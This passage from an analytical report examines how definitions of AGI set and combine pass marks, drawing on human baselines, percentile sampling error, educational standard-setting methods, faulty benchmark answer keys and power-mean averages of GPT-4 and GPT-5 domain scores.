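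| Level required | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile | Varies from test to test | None; a system's place in the distribution |
| Breadth required | "Most" tasks | Everything on the list | None; a profile of ten faculties |

Whether a system passes can depend on which group of people it is compared with, even when the test and the required percentile stay the same. Suppose that scores on a reasoning test have a standard deviation of 15 in every group, the pass mark is the group's median, and a system scores 105. If adults with a secondary education average 103, the system is at about the 55th percentile of that group and passes. If well-educated adults average 110, it is only at about the 37th percentile of that group and fails.

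### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts to measure progress toward AGI don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They cite the 2025 definition as one of these efforts. Their own list has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which combine several of the others.

| Faculty | Some of the abilities it covers |
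|---|---|
| Perception | Seeing, hearing, understanding text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer commands |
| Attention | Staying focused, ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | Forming concepts, learning from rewards, from practice or by watching others |
| Memory | Knowledge of the world, memory of events, remembering to do something later, forgetting what is out of date |
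| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, finding the best explanation, analogy, mathematics |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own limits, judging one's own confidence, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Planning, suppressing habits, switching between tasks, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Solving unfamiliar problems, writing algorithms, making scientific discoveries |
| Social cognition (composite) | Reading facial expressions, theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation |

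Burnell and colleagues base the list on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, as well as correlations between people's test scores. A patient who has lost an ability shows that it exists, even if healthy adults don't differ in it enough for factor analysis to detect it.

Burnell and colleagues' faculties differ from the ten domains of the 2025 definition in ways that would change a system's standing. Speed is worth ten points in the 2025 definition, but Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately for every kind of task. Theory of mind is worth only two points in the 2025 definition, but here it belongs to social cognition, which is a full faculty. Metacognition is also a faculty here. It has no domain in the 2025 definition, although the tests for hallucinations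 cover a little of it.

The two composites overlap with other faculties on the list, so requiring a good result in all ten would test some abilities twice. A system that cannot plan, for example, would do badly in executive functions and again in problem solving, which depends heavily on planning. Burnell and colleagues don't claim that their list is definitive, and they expect AI systems to develop abilities that fit none of its headings.

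Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Some tasks should be easy for people and others should test the limits of human ability. The questions should stay private, so that no system can train on them, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, with the same instructions, the same worked examples, the same format for answers and the same tools.
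3. Draw up a cognitive profile, which gives the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms in each faculty.

If a system scored higher than 910 of 1,000 people in reasoning and higher than 240 of them in social cognition, its profile would show 91% and 24%. Nobody has to decide how many points of reasoning make up for a point of social cognition, but someone still has to combine the task scores within each faculty. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. They don't choose between them, although the choice could considerably change how many people a system outscores.

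### What the 2026 framework leaves undecided

The framework sets no pass mark. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles: below the median in at least one faculty, above the median in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten. They don't say which of these would be AGI. They say that a system which lags behind humans in any of the ten can't match the generality of human intelligence, but they don't define "lags behind" numerically. Their paper profiles only hypothetical systems.

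They also leave open what is being tested. A product may combine a language model with a search engine and other tools, and Burnell and colleagues would rather test the whole product, since the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They concede that this can spoil a test, because a system that looks up historical events on the internet demonstrates search rather than memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Hendrycks and colleagues instead turn off external tools in their memory tests.

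Morris and colleagues had already considered whether the people in a human comparison should have tools. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they suggest comparing it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that person is the realistic alternative. This makes sense for a decision about cars but is awkward for a definition of general intelligence, because the human level would rise whenever people got better tools.

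Comparing people with language models on text is also difficult, because people take in text through their eyes or fingertips, while models receive it directly as data. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. They leave other senses, such as touch and smell, out of the detailed list because it is unclear how important those senses are for intelligence.

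The main limitation is the lack of suitable tests. Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks have large gaps in four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition). Many of the good benchmarks for other abilities are fully public, so systems may have trained on the questions. The team was working with academic researchers on private tests to fill the gaps. Without those tests, nobody can reliably profile all ten faculties, however large the human sample is.

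### The scores labelled "human-level"

The 2025 definition sets its mark for deduction at 86% on the dataset LogiQA 2.0. *LogiQA* (2020), the paper on the original version of the dataset, reports the same figure for human performance and a "ceiling performance" of 95%. On the Chinese version of the questions, the two figures are 88% and 96%. A system that scores 90% in English would therefore pass the 2025 definition's mark but remain below the human ceiling.

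The match suggests that the 86% was measured on the original questions, although Hendrycks and colleagues cite the paper on the revised dataset. If so, people may score differently on the revised questions. Some evidence suggests that the two versions differ in difficulty. The best result for RoBERTa, an early language model, was 35.31% in the 2020 paper, while a small version of RoBERTa scored 48.76% on LogiQA 2.0 in *GLoRE* (2023), a collection of logical reasoning tests. Differences in training could account for part of this gap, so it doesn't prove that people would also find the revised questions easier. It is still a reason to test people again before applying the same pass mark to the revised questions.

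Hendrycks and colleagues give two theory-of-mind marks, 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench, but don't say how many people took each test, who they were, or whether the figure is an average or a best score. The precision of these figures depends on the sample, not the number of decimal places. If ten people took a test and their scores had a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the margin of error around their average would be almost six points either way. An average of 87.5% would then be compatible with a true average of 82% or 93%.

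An average alone cannot be converted into a percentile. To compare a system with "a well-educated adult", the grader also needs the spread of scores among such adults.

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) has a better source of human data. Its benchmark takes questions from real examinations, including the Chinese civil service exam and the American admission tests for law and business schools, and takes human accuracy rates from statistics collected after the exams. Exam candidates have a strong reason to try hard, which volunteers may lack. But they are not a representative sample of adults, since they chose to apply and many prepared for the exam. The accuracy rates are also averages for single questions, so they don't show how many candidates did well on the whole set.

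Even with good human data, a system can match the human score on a dataset without having the human ability. RoBERTa matched human performance on NaN-NLI, a test of handling negation, with a score of 90.02%. *GLoRE* suggests that the model may have learned superficial patterns in the questions, which were generated from fixed rules. On ProofWriter, another logic test in the same collection, RoBERTa scored only 55.92%.

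### An average person and a panel of people

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet and colleagues introduced in 2025, has two human levels that are much further apart than those on LogiQA. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern changing according to an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new pattern. People averaged 60%, but each puzzle was solved by at least two people. The human level is therefore 60% if it means the average person's score, and 100% if it counts every puzzle that somebody in the group could solve.

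Such a gap can arise even when everyone in the group is equally able. Suppose that ten people try each task and that each has an independent 60% chance of solving it. About 99.8% of the tasks will then be solved by at least two people. Adding people to the panel raises the share of tasks that somebody solves without raising the average score.

The panel figure can show that a task is fair, because it rules out puzzles that no human can solve. As a pass mark, it would demand much more than a typical person can do. The ARC Prize, a competition for programs that solve these puzzles, set its main target at 85%. On ARC-AGI-2 this is 25 points above the average person and 15 below the panel, so a program that reached it would be well ahead of the average person but could still fail some puzzles that people can solve.

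### How many people a percentile needs

A profile like the one Burnell and colleagues propose is only as accurate as the human sample behind it. If a system truly outperforms a share p of the population and the sample has n people, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system at the median, a sample of 100 people gives a standard error of five percentage points, so the system could easily come out anywhere between the 40th and 60th percentiles. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to about the 47th to the 53rd.

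This matters most when a system has to pass in every faculty. With a sample of 100 people, a system truly at the 55th percentile has about a one in six chance of appearing to fall below the median in any one faculty. Over ten faculties, at least one such error is quite likely. Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to report the uncertainty around every estimate. They note that uncertainty also arises because tasks may be badly worded or fail to isolate the intended faculty, and because AI systems can give very different answers when they repeat the same task.

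Estimating high percentiles requires even larger samples. If a system is at the true 99th percentile, the chance that none of 100 sampled people outperforms it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The system would then appear to have reached Level 5 of Morris's scale, which requires outperforming all humans, even though one person in a hundred is better. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal the highest score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They also warned that even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

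### Human level in everything at once

Suppose that the sample is large enough and that everyone agrees on the median as the human level. A system with ten abilities must still reach it ten times, which only one person in 11 could do if the abilities follow a normal curve and each pair correlates at 0.5. The proof of that share takes two lines:

1. Write each ability as Xᵢ = (G − Eᵢ)/√2, where G and E₁ to E₁₀ are independent standard normal variables, so that each Xᵢ has a median of zero and each pair correlates at 0.5.
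2. Xᵢ is at least zero exactly when G is at least Eᵢ, so all ten are at least zero exactly when G is the largest of 11 independent draws from the same distribution, which has a probability of 1/11.

In the proof, G acts as a general factor that accounts for half of the differences between people in each ability. This is in the middle of the 30 to 70% range that the OECD review gives for single tests. About one person in 27 would reach all ten medians if the general factor accounted for 30%, and about one in six if it accounted for 70%. Most people would therefore miss at least one median anywhere in this range.

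G is equally likely to take any place among the 11 draws, so a person is equally likely to be at or above the median on any number of abilities from zero to ten. Two people in 11 are therefore at or above the median on at least nine abilities, three in 11 on at least eight, and five in 11 on at least six.

Levels of AGI leaves open what share of tasks a system must pass to count as passing "most" of them. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual humans are also uneven and are still generally intelligent. Elsewhere they say that passing the majority of a benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. If there are ten abilities and the pass mark for each is the median, 45% of people would pass at least six and 18% would pass at least nine. The framework allows either requirement, although they reflect quite different ideas of a general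 system.

Changing the mark on each ability has an even larger effect:

| Mark on each of ten abilities | People who reach all ten, if each pair correlates at 0.5 | If the abilities are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 60% | 35% |
| 50th percentile | 9% (one in 11) | 0.1% (one in 1,024) |
| 90th percentile | 0.16% (about one in 600) | One in ten billion |

Even a mark that nine people in ten pass on each test leaves 40% of people with at least one fail.

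In the 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median in one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations. The first claim is hard to accept, because if faculties correlate at 0.5, ten out of 11 people fall below the median in at least one. Some of them may well struggle somewhere, but being slightly worse than average at one thing is not usually a significant weakness.

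They also say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. A system exactly at all ten medians matches a person in everything only if that person is at or below all ten medians, which by symmetry is again true of one person in 11. Their claim about the 99th percentile holds up better. At most 1% of people exceed the system in each faculty, so at most 10% exceed it in at least one, and it matches at least 90% of people in all ten.

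The 2025 definition is stricter than a requirement to reach the median once in each domain. It requires the level of a typical or average well-educated adult on six tests of fluency and ten tests of speed. If that level is the median and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5, one in 17 well-educated adults would earn all 16 points. For theory of mind, a system must reach the human-level score on both datasets. If those scores are averages that half of people reach, and the two tests correlate at 0.5, two thirds of people would not earn the points.

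### A typical person or a proficient one

Hendrycks and colleagues have a reply to this, since they say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual. A definition can coherently reserve the term AGI for systems that match an unusually capable and well-rounded person rather than a typical one. Such a person could exist, unlike a composite of the best specialists in every field.

The reply keeps the definition consistent, but it changes what a fail means. Hendrycks and colleagues base their method on humans because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. If most humans would fail the checklist, failing it can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Passing would still be strong evidence that a system has the breadth of ability found in people.

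Whether a proficient person is the right standard depends partly on what the definition is for. Morris and colleagues match most earlier definitions to their Competent level but place OpenAI's, which requires systems to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", closer to the Exceptional level. An employer deciding whether to replace a specialist would compare the system with other specialists. Someone who wants to know whether a machine has the kind of general intelligence people have has no reason to require it to reach the 90th percentile in anything.

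A better argument for requiring something in every domain is that AI systems can have far deeper weaknesses than ordinary people. A person slightly below the median in memory still remembers yesterday's conversation, while GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. If the pass mark in every domain were lowered to the 1st percentile of adults, at least 90% of people would pass all ten, however scores in the domains are correlated, and a system that could not form new memories would still fail.

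## How examiners set pass marks, and how often a pass mark errs

Long before anyone wrote an AGI checklist, examination boards had to turn descriptions of a competent person into pass marks, a process called standard setting. In *Setting Passing Scores*, a teaching text for examiners, Cizek (1996) uses measurement specialist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. The performance standard is the minimally adequate level of ability for some purpose, and the passing score is the point on a test's scale that represents it. In the 2025 definition of AGI, "a well-educated adult" is the performance standard, while 85% on a test of physical common sense is a passing score.

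### Three ways to set a mark

The most widely applied method, according to *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, is the one William Angoff described in 1971. It has five steps:

1. The organisers choose judges who know the subject and the candidates. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, recommend 10 to 15.
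2. The judges agree on a description of the borderline candidate, who is only just good enough to pass.
3. For each question, every judge estimates how many of 100 borderline candidates would answer correctly.
4. The judges discuss the questions on which they disagree, look at real results if there are any, and estimate again. The University of Edinburgh (2024) asks its judges to discuss a question when their estimates differ by more than 20 in 100.
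5. The organisers average the final estimates for each question and add up the averages.

Here are the final estimates of three judges for an invented test of five questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 55 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 340 | 285 | 275 | 300 |

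A total of 300 means that a borderline candidate would get three of the five questions right on average, so the pass mark is 60%, although nobody chose that figure directly. If the examiners replaced question 1 with one as hard as question 5, the mark would drop to 48%. The mark also depends on how the organisers combine the judges' estimates. Zieky and Perie allow the median as well as the mean, and the median judge here (B) would set the mark at 57%.

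In the bookmark method, each judge makes a single decision. The organisers arrange the questions from easiest to hardest, and each judge puts a bookmark at the point where a borderline candidate stops being likely to answer correctly. The method's developers defined "likely" as a probability of at least 0.67. The organisers then use item response theory to convert the bookmark into a pass mark. They can't just count the questions before the bookmark, such as 60 out of 100, because a borderline candidate will miss some of the easier questions and get some of the harder ones right.

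In the simplest model of this kind, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 questions, with difficulties evenly spaced from −2 to 2, and the bookmark is at question 60, which has a difficulty of 0.38. A person with a 0.67 chance of answering that question correctly has an ability of 0.38 + ln(0.67/0.33), or 1.09. Adding up this person's chances on all 100 questions gives a pass mark of about 70. If "likely" meant a probability of 0.5, the same bookmark would give a pass mark of about 57.

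In the contrasting-groups method, judges assess people instead of questions. They sort candidates whose work they know into qualified and unqualified, without seeing their test scores. Examiners then set the pass mark at the score where a candidate is as likely to be qualified as not. If 40% of the candidates who scored 66 to 70 are qualified, and 60% of those who scored 71 to 75 are, the pass mark is about 70. This choice assumes that passing an unqualified candidate is as bad as failing a qualified one. Zieky and Perie consider the method's theoretical rationale the strongest of any they describe, and they suggest having at least 100 people in each group.

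The contrasting-groups method may also be the best one for machines. An Angoff panel can estimate how an educated adult would do on a test of physical common sense, but this does not show that a machine with the same score has common sense. Researchers could ask experts to judge many AI systems on other work that needs common sense, then find the test score that best separates the systems that have it from those that don't. This would help to answer Hernández-Orallo's objection to borrowed human tests. It would be difficult, though, to find 100 systems in each group that are not closely related.

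### The same test with different marks

In 1976 Andrews and Hecht had eight judges set the pass mark for a professional certification exam by two different methods. The exam had 180 multiple-choice questions with four options each. With Ebel's method, the judges sorted the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimated how many of each kind a borderline candidate would get right. With Nedelsky's, they crossed out the options that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong and assumed that the candidate would guess among the rest. The pass mark was 69% by Ebel's method and 46% by Nedelsky's, as Glass (1976) reported in *Standards and Criteria*. Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63% at the lower one, assuming that the average candidate got half the questions right.

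Nedelsky's method probably accounts for part of the gap. The candidate's chance on a question is 0.5 if two options remain and 1 if one remains, so no question can have a value between 0.5 and 1. Cizek reports a suggestion that judges are reluctant to give a question a 1, which would lower the pass mark.

The gap between methods can be much smaller. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* compares ways of setting the pass mark on a clinical exam for trainee doctors. For senior trainees, the Angoff mark was 57%, while two methods based on the results of borderline candidates both gave 53%, but the difference was not statistically significant. For junior trainees, the Angoff marks were significantly lower than the others at every station of the exam. So we can't say that the Angoff method is always stricter or always more lenient.

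*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* notes that most of the literature finds that different methods produce different pass marks. It cites the measurement specialist Brennan, who saw little reason to expect the methods to agree. Zieky and Perie say that equally qualified and well-trained judges will also set different marks, and that there is no "true" mark for a perfect panel to find.

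### Glass's objection and the replies

In a 1978 journal article, Glass used such disagreements to argue against pass marks in general. He wrote that every attempt to set one is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". He objected to the idea that a point on a continuous scale separates competent people from incompetent ones. He did not object to testing itself, and he accepted that scores usually correlate with things that matter.

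He argues that minimal competence doesn't exist. Whatever reading level someone sets as the minimum for being a successful parent, some successful parents read below it. Toxicologists had similarly given up the "minimal lethal dose" because no dose kills nearly all animals of a species while a slightly smaller dose kills none. He also argues that a percentage means little without the questions. Seventh-grade pupils in New Jersey averaged 86% on addition problems set out vertically and 46% on those set out horizontally, so whether pupils reached a pass mark of 70% for addition would depend on the layout.

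Glass argued that making the methods more mathematical doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because somebody still has to decide how bad each kind of error is or how to weight different outcomes. He preferred to ask only whether scores go up or down. He admitted that this raises the question of how large a fall is acceptable, but he thought people would agree more easily about change than about absolute levels.

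James Popham and others replied in the same year that a mark can rest on judgement without being capricious. Cizek later developed this view by comparing standard setting to due process in law. He held that a mark is good if examiners reach it by properly following a rational set of rules. Professional guidelines from 1985 recommended that examiners publish the method, the reasons for the mark, the judges' qualifications and the size of the measurement error near the mark. Zieky and Perie advise keeping records detailed enough for someone to reconstruct and defend every step later.

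Michael Scriven replied to Glass that having no standards would do more harm than having arbitrary ones. In *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn summarises Scriven and Popham as arguing that pass marks are justified by their use in improving education, though he is not sure his summary is quite fair to them.

These replies concede that a pass mark is a judgement, which was much of Glass's point. But they also give a way to compare pass marks, by asking who chose each one, how and for what purpose. A mark that a panel set after studying every question and looking at real results is easier to defend than one somebody chose because it sounded demanding.

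### The round marks of AGI checklists

Glass called one common way of choosing a pass mark "counting backwards from 100%". The examiner starts from the idea that everyone should get everything right, makes an allowance for slips and stops at a convenient number. In 1973 the educationist Ralph Tyler put mastery at 85%, allowing 15% for the lapses that everyone makes. A school programme called IPI used 85% as the pass mark for more than 400 skills tests. Emrick objected that mastery might mean 60% for some skills and 90% or more for others.

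The 23 marks of 80, 85, 90 and 95% in the 2025 definition look very similar. Hendrycks and colleagues may have had a reason for each one, but they name no judges and describe no procedure, so the defence of pass marks as careful judgements doesn't apply to these marks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says such choices require disclosure. It also rates the definition highly for measuring systems against population norms, which is too generous because the definition does this with the percentiles on Raven's matrices but not with the 80% mark for reading clock faces.

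Using the same pass mark for tests of different difficulty is a known mistake in education. *Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods* argues that the custom of passing everyone who scores 10 or 12 out of 20 is unfair. An Angoff panel could set a separate pass mark for each test in the AGI definition. Zieky and Perie expect such a panel to need at least two days, which would not be much work for a definition this important.

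A panel's marks might be unrealistic too. Glass describes nine judges who said what share of American pupils should get each question right in a national assessment. For about half of the questions they chose "more than 80%", and their targets were generally above the pupils' actual results. People who set marks without human data may likewise be describing what they hope an educated adult can do.

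Glass's objection is weaker against the few marks that come from measured human scores, because he accepted comparisons with other people as fair evidence. Even the round marks have one advantage over letting each grader decide, which is that they are already public, so nobody can quietly change them when a new system comes close to passing.

### Borrowed marks in AI research

Some AI researchers take their pass marks from professional exams. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tests language models on cybersecurity questions. Its human expert baseline is 80%, the typical pass mark for exams by the network company Cisco. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) uses the 70% pass mark of one certifying body but notes that another adjusts its mark to the difficulty of each version of the exam.

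A pass mark can mislead when it is reused for a different test, because examiners set it for particular questions. A score of 80% on other questions could be easier or harder to reach. The mark also represents a minimally competent professional, so "expert baseline" is a misleading name. Such a professional can still be better than most candidates, however. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* cites exam results in which only 233 of 691 people passed.

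*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) discusses how to interpret the "appropriate" level of accuracy that the EU's AI Act requires, including whether a developer should compare a system with an average person or the best one, and whether the system must do better on one measure or on all of them. People who write an AGI checklist face the same choices, but under the Act these choices determine whether a product is good enough to deploy.

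Graders are another source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models in mental health. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.087 and 0.295. This suggests that they had no shared idea of what they were rating. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes minimum reliability scores of 0.70 and 0.80 for AI evaluations, but warns that meeting them could become a formality, since consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing. The 51 points that the 2025 definition leaves to graders mostly concern simpler matters than psychiatric safety, so graders would probably agree more often, but they would need to demonstrate that agreement.

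### Chance near the mark

A test is a sample of the questions that examiners could have asked. Suppose a system would answer 88% of all such questions correctly and the pass mark is "over 85%". On a test of 100 questions, the system needs at least 86 correct answers to pass. Its expected score is 88 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 3.2, so it fails about 22% of the time because of which questions happen to be chosen. The next table gives the chance of a wrong verdict for several true rates of correct answers and test lengths.

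| True rate | Correct verdict | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | Fail | 18% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 86% | Pass | 43% | 28% | 19% |
| 88% | Pass | 22% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 90% | Pass | 7% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

These errors are rare on long tests unless the system is very close to the pass mark. Chance is therefore a minor problem for large public datasets, but it matters more when a grader writes 100 fresh questions to check that a system hasn't memorised the originals.

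Examiners can make wrongful passes less likely by adding a margin to the pass mark. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* also reports its marks with one standard error added, which raises the Angoff mark for senior trainees from 57 to 60%. On the 100-question test, one standard error is 3.6 points, so a system would need 89 correct answers to pass. The system with a true rate of 82% would then pass 4% of the time instead of 18%, but the one with a true rate of 88% would fail 55% of the time.

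Errors accumulate when a system has to pass several tests. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five tests, and the chances are independent, it passes all five only 33% of the time. With ten tests, this falls to 11%. Assuming independence is reasonable here, even though abilities correlate, because bad luck with the questions on one test doesn't affect the questions on another. The 2025 definition's all-or-nothing rule for visual reasoning requires a system to pass several tests in this way.

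A system with a true rate of 88% on each of five 100-question tests has about a 30% chance of scoring over 85% on all of them, but a 97% chance of averaging over 85%. Zieky and Perie make the same point about school exams: when candidates must pass every part separately, the least reliable part controls the result. Averaging isn't always better, since it can pass someone who reads English well but can't speak it. But a checklist that requires a pass on every test needs longer tests than one that uses an average.

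Glass describes what can happen when several marks apply at once. In 1975 a Florida school district defined intellectual disability as an IQ below 75, which covered about 10% of its pupils. It switched to a definition that required a pupil to score below the mark on several measures. Few pupils met the new definition, so that September many who had met the old one moved into ordinary classes, whose teachers had neither the training nor the materials to teach them. The district soon went back to the old definition. Each new mark may have looked reasonable by itself, but apparently nobody had calculated how many pupils would fall below all of them.

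Repeated attempts cause the opposite error. A system with a true rate of 82% has an 18% chance of passing the 100-question test on a single attempt. If its developer can try five times with new questions and report the best result, the chance rises to 63%. A pass therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

### Wrong answer keys

A perfect system can lose marks if the official answers are wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 15 popular tests by giving the questions to several language models and inspecting every question that at least one model got wrong. One question in GSM8K, the arithmetic test in the 2025 definition, has no right answer because it begins with ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls".

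Estimates differ on how many GSM8K questions have such faults. Vendrow and colleagues give 5% in their text, but their table lists 26 bad questions and one wrong answer among 300, which is 9%. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers and nine ambiguous questions among 1,000, or 2%. It compared the official answers with those of a single model, so it could have missed some. Vendrow and colleagues may also have missed some, because *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports invalid GSM8K questions that were not in their results.

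The effect on a pass mark is easy to calculate. If a share e of the questions is faulty, and a system answers a share t of the sound questions correctly and matches the official answer on a share m of the faulty ones, its score is

(1 − e)t + em

The 2025 definition's pass mark for GSM8K is 95%. If 2% of the questions are faulty and a system matches none of their official answers, it needs about 97% on the sound questions to pass. On the same assumption, it needs 100% if 5% are faulty, and it can't pass if 9% are faulty, because it can score at most 91%.

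Leading models evidently give the expected answers to some faulty questions in GSM8K, since Vendrow and colleagues found that the rate of faulty questions was higher than the error rate reported for those models. A model can do this by choosing the intended reading of an ambiguous question or by memorising the answers. At a pass mark of 95%, a careful system that objects to impossible questions may do worse than one that has seen the test before. This has a limited effect on the verdict because meeting the GSM8K mark is sufficient but not necessary.

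Faulty answers do more harm where a system must reach the mark to pass. With the 85% mark for ImageNet, a perfect system could fail only if more than 15% of the labels were wrong. The 95% mark for geometry on the MATH dataset allows for only 5% wrong answers. Questions about images can be much less reliable than those about arithmetic. Vendrow and colleagues rejected 352 of 600 questions in VQA v2.0, which asks about photographs. One asked whether a baby was wearing socks, but the picture did not show this.

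Removing the faulty questions also exposed real mistakes by the models. In early 2025, no leading model got a perfect score on most of the cleaned tests, although the tasks were simple. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. A mark of 95% on the original GSM8K cannot distinguish a system that makes no arithmetic mistakes from one that makes a few, because a system can lose the last five points to either faulty questions or real errors.

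### Prompts and settings

A system's score also depends on how the tester asks the questions. *CyberCertBench* gives each model five worked examples and turns off the randomness in its answers. Vendrow and colleagues gave no examples, kept some randomness and told most models to think step by step. Some testers check which option the model assigns the highest probability instead of asking for a written answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this method can overstate ability by favouring models that suit the test's format.

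Longer tests reduce errors due to chance, but they make the result depend more on the test settings. Suppose a different prompt or access to a calculator raises the share of questions a system gets right on average from 84% to 87%. If passing requires more than 85%, the change raises the system's chance of passing from 35% to 68% on a 100-question test, and from 18% to 97% on a 1,000-question test. Two careful testers using different settings could then reach opposite verdicts on the same system, and each would probably get the same result if they repeated the test.

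## Recalculating the same scores with other weights, floors and averages

A system's overall score depends on how testers combine its domain scores, even if they all agree on the score in each domain. GPT-5's published profile gives 57% as a simple average, about 64% with weights drawn from human data, 15% with one stricter kind of average and practically zero with another. GPT-4 doesn't beat GPT-5 in any domain, so it never scores higher overall under these rules, but the choice of rule changes how far apart the two models appear to be and how far GPT-5 appears to be from AGI.

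The domains are easier to compare as percentages, so GPT-5's seven points out of ten for reasoning become 70%.

### Floors and final bars

A floor is the simplest alternative to an average. The table counts the domains in which each model reaches a given floor.

| Floor | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above zero | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 30% | 5 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 8 |
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 85% | 0 | 3 |

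GPT-5 reaches 85% only in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It fails any floor above zero because it scores zero in long-term memory storage. Lowering the floor from 85% to 1% would reduce the number of domains it fails from seven to one, but it would still fail overall.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system with amnesia that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in memory storage, for a total of 90%. It passes a final bar of 85% or 90% but fails one of 95%, and it fails any floor that requires a score above zero in every domain. A 90% bar would therefore count the system with amnesia as AGI but exclude a system with no serious weakness that scores 89% in all ten domains.

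With ten equally weighted domains, an overall pass mark above 90% also sets a floor for each domain. If the pass mark is T%, a system with full marks in nine domains needs at least (10T − 900)% in the tenth, which is 50% for a pass mark of 95%, 20% for 92% and 0% for 90%. Either a pass mark above 90% or a separate floor would therefore fail any system that scores zero in one domain. The separate floor is more precise, because a pass mark of 95% also fails a system that scores 94% in every domain.

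If every domain had a floor, a well-educated adult who was born deaf would fail the test by scoring close to zero in auditory processing, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Each floor therefore needs its own justification. The case for a floor is stronger for memory storage than for hearing, because a deaf person can get most of the same information by reading, while no other domain on the list replaces the ability to retain what one has just learned.

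### Averages that penalise weak domains

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, a single-author preprint by Fares Fourati, looks for something between a simple average and a floor. It uses a family of averages called power means. For domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, the power mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another:

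- At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which is fully compensatory.
- At p = 0 the formula itself breaks down, but its limit is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.
- At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/s over all the domains.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

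The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means differ little when the scores are fairly even. For scores of 96, 82 and 55 in three domains, they are 77.7, 75.7 and 73.5. If the 55 drops to 5, they become 61, 34 and 13.

Fourati plots M(p) for every value of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve, which he calls the area under the curve. If a system has the same score in every domain, its curve is flat and the area equals that score. If its scores are uneven, the curve falls steeply as p decreases. He applies this method to the domain scores from the first version of the 2025 definition, in which GPT-5 had a total of 58%.

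| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 is thus more than halfway to AGI on a simple average and less than a quarter of the way there by area.

He argues that unevenness should be penalised because human abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He points out that people with poor working memory also tend to reason less well. But if a weakness in one ability drags others down, their scores already reflect it, so a stricter average counts it twice. GPT-5 also earned full marks in mathematics and 70% in reasoning despite scoring zero for memory storage. That gap evidently doesn't hold back every other ability, though it would matter a great deal in a job that lasts for weeks.

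### What a zero is worth

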